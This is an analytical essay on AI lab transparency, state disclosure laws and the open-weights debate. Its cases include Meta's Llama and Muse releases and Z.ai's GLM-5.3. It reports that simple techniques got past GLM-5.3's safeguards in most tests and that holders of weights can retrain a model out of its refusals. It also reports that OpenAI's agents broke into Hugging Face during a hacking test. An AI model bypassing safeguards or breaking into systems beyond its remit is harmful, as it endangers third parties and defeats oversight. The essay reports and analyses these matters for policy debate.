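Safety claims and benchmark scores are harder to check than proofs, which readers can verify line by line. The claim that a model rarely deceives its users covers countless situations, so no document can settle it. If the model has been released, outsiders can search for counterexamples through the paid interface, and one clear case of deception would refute a claim that it never deceives users. Confirming that it does so only once in a million conversations would require the company's own records. If the company uses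 the model only internally, outsiders cannot search for counterexamples unless it gives them access.

### Whether safety is a pretext

OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4, and critics suspect that labs cite safety to make a commercial motive look respectable. Secrecy alone can't show whether the critics are right, because a training method that would help a rival would often help a reckless developer too, and a lab's leaders may sincerely want to prevent both. Cases where safety and competition would lead a lab to different decisions are more useful evidence.

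Disclosing some facts would hurt a company commercially but be of little use to anyone planning harm. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, proposes that companies publish the computing power used to train each model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company wants to be "extremely transparent". Ritchie points out that companies already know this figure and could share it right away. The figure would reveal little about how to build a model, though it would help rivals judge a lab's efficiency. A lab could object that publishing such figures encourages a race to build larger models. This objection would be more credible if the lab published other facts that hurt it, such as failed safety tests.

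Anthropic's reports on the misuse of its models are a partial example. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes a September 2026 report that includes cases of a surveillance system monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali and guidance software for weapons in Yemen. A company can't enjoy admitting that people used its product for such things. But the reports also advertise Anthropic's vigilance, and the company chooses the cases. Allison-Hope and Wallace want companies' disclosures to be more consistent and comparable, which would give companies less choice over what to report.

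Another test is whether a lab gives auditors access. A lab worried only about misuse can let a few trusted people examine the model and the test records under a confidentiality agreement. The agreement would also protect trade secrets, so granting access does not show that safety is the lab's main motive. Refusing access reveals more about its motives. The lab might fear leaks, but if it already trusts contractors and business partners with similar material, it more likely fears what the auditors would find.

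A lab that calls a capability too dangerous to describe should also be willing to lose money by delaying or restricting its sale. This is an imperfect test of the lab's sincerity, because a company can monitor its customers and cut them off, but it cannot take back a published method. Still, if a lab sells a capability to almost anyone with few controls, it is hard to believe that danger is why it won't explain how the capability works.

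### How far disclosure laws replace scrutiny by peers

Companies can cut back on voluntary openness when it becomes inconvenient. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Several American states now require some disclosure by law.

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) summarises the requirements in California and New York. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, their plans for managing serious risks, and to report critical incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within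 72 hours. Fines for a first violation go up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

Published frameworks let outsiders hold a company to its promises and make it harder for the company to abandon them quietly. Incident reporting requirements limit selective publication because the company can't lawfully keep quiet about the failures they cover. Whistleblower protection helps the only people who can compare a company's public claims with its internal records. But none of these requirements gives a rival the data or weights to test a claim independently. Evidence from Europe suggests similar limits. Wan and colleagues found that companies that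 had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than others, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. Because companies choose whether to sign, the code may not have caused the difference.

Audits come closer to a real check because the auditor can look inside the company. But unlike the rival scientists Merton described, an auditor doesn't win credit for finding a mistake and can't keep looking indefinitely. If a company selects and pays its own auditor, the auditor may also have reason to avoid finding too much. The value of Illinois's audits will also depend heavily on whether auditors test companies' claims about their models or only check whether the companies followed their own procedures.

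Strauss and colleagues propose a broader arrangement for high-risk uses of AI. Approved academics would get limited samples of a system's usage records, auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies and researchers would get legal protection for taking part. If the academics were free to publish what they found, this would restore some of the scrutiny Merton had in mind without requiring a company to reveal how it builds its models.

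## What releasing model weights shares and what it risks

Releasing a model's weights lets anyone examine, use and alter the model, whereas an audit lets only a few approved people examine it. The developer can't take the weights back. Meta is the company most associated with such releases, and its policy has changed several times.

### From Llama to Muse

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta could no longer choose who got the model once one recipient had passed on a copy.

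Llama 2 followed in July 2023 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users still needed Meta's permission, and the licence prohibited using the model's output to improve a competing language model. Although Llama 2 was easier to get than the first LLaMA, Meta disclosed less about its training data. The first LLaMA paper listed the public datasets used and the share of each, in enough detail for outsiders to assemble a similar collection. The Llama 2 paper described the data only as a new mix from public sources, which made it harder to study how Meta had made the model.

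In a July 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open models would spread the benefits of AI, keep power from concentrating in a few companies and be safer because more people could examine them. He also gave commercial reasons. Meta did not want to depend on a rival's closed platform, as it depended on Apple's for its phone apps, and outside developers would build tools that made Llama better. Giving models away also cost Meta little revenue, because selling access to them wasn't its business.

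That last reason holds only while Meta has no models to sell. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. On April 8, 2026, the company launched its first closed model, Muse Spark, according to the newsletter article *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*.

Meta has since partly reversed course. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that the company announced a new focus on open weights in August 2026. Two Muse models now have downloadable weights. The smaller, Muse Glimmer, has 30 billion weights, and Meta released it on August 10 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes the larger, a version of Muse Spark with 816 billion weights that Meta calls Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing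 Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model's licence has "limited commercial terms".

Three days before that release, Meta had introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as its most capable models. Developers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's interface, and according to *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, subscribers to Meta's coding product can use the Full version. Neither announcement offers the weights. Meta now gives away smaller or older models and keeps its best ones closed, which fits the commercial reasoning of 2024 better than the principle.

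OpenAI made a similar choice in August 2025, when it released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weights language models since GPT-2, but kept its strongest models closed.

Chinese developers now lead in open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text there had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The count leaves out customers who go directly to companies such as OpenAI, so it overstates open models' share of all AI use.

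### What a release contains

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, divides a model into weights, training data and code. How much a release shares also depends on its licence and on the recipe, which is the developer's account of how it chose and mixed the data and trained the model.

| Part | What it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, alter it by further training, and inspect its internal activity |
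| Code | Repeat the steps by which the developer prepared the data and trained the model |
| Training data | Check whether the model saw test questions in training, and trace what it learned to its source |
| Recipe | Understand the developer's choices and, with the other parts and enough computing power, rebuild the model |
| Licence | Do these things lawfully, within its conditions |

Releasing a model's weights lets outsiders reproduce its results but not rebuild the model. If a developer reports a test score, anyone with the weights and the test can rerun it. Rebuilding the model to find out why it scores so well requires the training data, the code and the training method. Of the five things that OpenAI withheld about GPT-4, releasing the weights would have revealed only the architecture, including the model's size. Some developers explain their methods separately. DeepSeek did so in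 its January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1, but the company did not release the training data.

Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. The Verge's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* (2024) reported that Llama did not meet the definition when the Initiative published it that year. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence the Initiative approves, but the licence alone does not make them open-source AI.

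A few less prominent projects do release everything. A public consortium trained the Swiss model Apertus on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives the example of Olmo, a model from the nonprofit institute Ai2. Researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and used copies of the model saved during training to track how it memorised or forgot that information, which would have been impossible with only the finished weights.

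Releasing a model's weights only partly meets Merton's norm of communism, because it shares a product more than the findings behind it. Similarly, if a chemist handed out samples of a new compound but kept the synthesis secret, colleagues could test the compound and find new uses for it, but they couldn't learn how to make it.

Even when a lab releases a model's weights, the licence can limit how others use them. Under Merton's norms, a discoverer gets recognition but almost no control over how the discovery is used. Meta, by contrast, kept some control over who could build a business on Llama. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the Chinese developer Z.ai allows nearly any use of its GLM-5.3 model but sets a condition for businesses that sell access to it.

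### The case for releasing weights

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces an open letter of July 24, 2026, the broadest statement of the advocates' case for open weights. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter by August 3, including Nvidia, Meta, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation.

Much of the signatories' case rests on independent study. They write that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas a broad community can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. This is close to the scrutiny that Merton thought kept self-interest out of claims, and the quick correction of the claim that Llama 2 contained a literal map of the world shows that it can work. But studying one model is of limited use in checking claims about another, and researchers with Muse Spark Open still can't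 inspect Muse Wonder.

The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, where many readers find and fix flaws. The comparison is weaker for fixing flaws than for finding them. Users of ordinary software protect themselves by installing the repaired version, but if a model's flaw is that it helps criminals, the criminals will keep using the old version.

Open weights also let researchers and customers keep the model they started with, because nobody can change or withdraw a copy on their own computers, as a company can with a closed model. In June 2026 a US export-control order restricted access to two Anthropic models by nationality. Anthropic could not practically enforce this on a shared cloud service, so it switched both off worldwide, The Next Web reports. A scientist halfway through a study of either model would have lost access to it, as would a business that relied on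 it.

Local control also lets companies keep sensitive data in-house and adapt a model to their work. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. The largest models need far more powerful hardware. To run on a desk, Muse Spark Open needs two linked Apple computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. In Mozilla's survey, developers named the cost of computing more often than any other difficulty with open models.

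Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power (Newsroom America, *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk*, 2026). If a few companies control the best AI, they can set its price, decide who may use it and perhaps gain political power. An open model that is nearly as good limits all of this. Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by about four months on average, and US and British government testers have found similar gaps. A company that overcharged or shut out its customers could therefore lose many of them to a free alternative.

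However, open weights spread the use of AI more than the ability to make it. Few organisations can afford to train such models, so everyone else depends on those few continuing to release them, and a company can stop, as Meta showed in April 2026. Funding may also be a problem. Mozilla reported in July that open models handled about a third of AI use but earned only 4% of the revenue. Advocates can reply that users keep whatever a company has already released, though this permanence also worries critics.

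### The case for caution

Demis Hassabis's warning to Musk in January 2016, that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger to the world, was about systems that did not yet exist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific case in a statement that Anthropic published on July 27, 2026. He called open-weights models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But if a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack, he argued, open weights may make it riskier, for three reasons:

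- Safeguards are very hard to maintain, because whoever has the weights can retrain the model to comply with requests it used to refuse.
- The developer can hardly monitor use. A company with a closed model can screen requests and shut down accounts, but it sees nothing of what happens on someone else's computer.
- Nobody can recall the weights. If a danger comes to light a month after release, the copies are already out.

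The advocates who signed the July letter concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer’s control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They disagree with critics of release about how much harm follows and whether defenders gain more from access than attackers do.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen its safeguards, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told them he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds.

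In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks on its own and that its safeguards are inadequate. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic concludes that the release significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though defenders can benefit from the same abilities.

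Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so others need to check the comparison. Evidence from outside Anthropic supports its findings on capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weights model. The security firm Irregular reached a similar result, with GLM-5.3 completing 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The figures on safeguards are Anthropic's own, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and try to reproduce them. Z.ai's openness made it easier for a rival to criticise its model, which is how Merton expected science to work.

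How much the release matters depends on its marginal risk, meaning the harm it lets people do that they couldn't already do with existing tools. OpenAI tried to measure this before releasing gpt-oss. It retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that the retrained model was still less capable than its closed model o3 and added little to what other open models could do.

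The same reasoning is less reassuring for GLM-5.3. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had comparable abilities about five months earlier, but Anthropic offered it only to trusted defenders, so criminals could not have used it instead. But Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by further training GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June. A skilled group with enough computing power might have produced a similar model itself. Most criminals lack the skill or the computing power, so the release probably added some risk, though less than a comparison with a world without open models would suggest.

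Measuring each release against the one before can also understate the total risk. Ten releases can each pass the test because they add only a little risk, yet together add a lot.

Both advocates and critics of open release can cite the lag between closed and open models. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as similar to those of a closed model released four months before it. Advocates can say that blocking one open release would achieve little, since another developer will soon match it. Critics can say that the delay gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic reports that the defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

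A few months may be enough to repair much of the most important software, but would be of little use against a new disease. Amodei fears that capable models could help people quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, the July letter's claim that broad access helps defenders could hold for cybersecurity but not for biology. He says testing should settle whether this worry is justified, and he allows that new training methods may make open weights safer.

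The advocates answer that closed models are dangerous too. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform where many open models are published. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that this counts against keeping AI in a "walled garden". The break-in shows that keeping weights secret doesn't make a model safe, but it is little evidence that releasing them would make it safer, because OpenAI could at least stop its own agents.

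### What Washington considered, and who stood to gain

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the July letter was prompted by Kimi K3, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot that had come close to the best American models. PPC Land describes mid-July reports that parts of the Trump administration were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese models, which is much narrower than a ban on releasing weights. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models in general, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads their letter as an attempt to head off any such limits. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

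Amodei also opposed the ban. He argued that it would do nothing about misuse because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The letter's signatories prefer protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". They and Amodei disagree more about this than about a ban. If nobody can recall a model, waiting for demonstrated harm means acting too late to contain it, but testing in advance lets someone block releases over harms that may never happen.

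Companies on both sides of the debate have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it gains when more organisations run their own. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed a ban. Microsoft rents out computing power. Meta benefits when the models it builds into its apps are cheap and rivals can't charge much for theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, which free alternatives undercut.

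The companies' positions only partly match these interests. Google and OpenAI signed the letter although both offer mostly closed models, and Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Amodei opposed a ban that, as he noted, would have protected American AI companies from competition, which makes his denial of a commercial motive more credible. But he also called for stricter limits on chip sales to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Both measures would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Mishcon de Reya adds that an industry that has been sued for training on allegedly pirated books needs to explain its complaints about distillation more fully.

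Anthropic's arguments have also shifted with its position. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company objected that other companies' models already had the same capability, which is an argument from marginal risk. The Next Web points out that open-weights advocates made much the same argument a month later. Even if this is inconsistent, it doesn't show that either argument is wrong.

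Merton's norm of disinterestedness relies on scrutiny rather than pure motives, so a company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, not to reject it. Rejecting every argument made by someone with a stake would rule out both Nvidia's case for open weights and Anthropic's case for caution, and would teach nobody anything about the risk. Outsiders can check some of the claims, such as how easily GLM-5.3's safeguards fail or how far open models lag behind closed ones. They will find it much harder to check whether open weights will prevent a concentration of power, or whether attackers will gain more than defenders, so each company's interest deserves the most suspicion on those questions.
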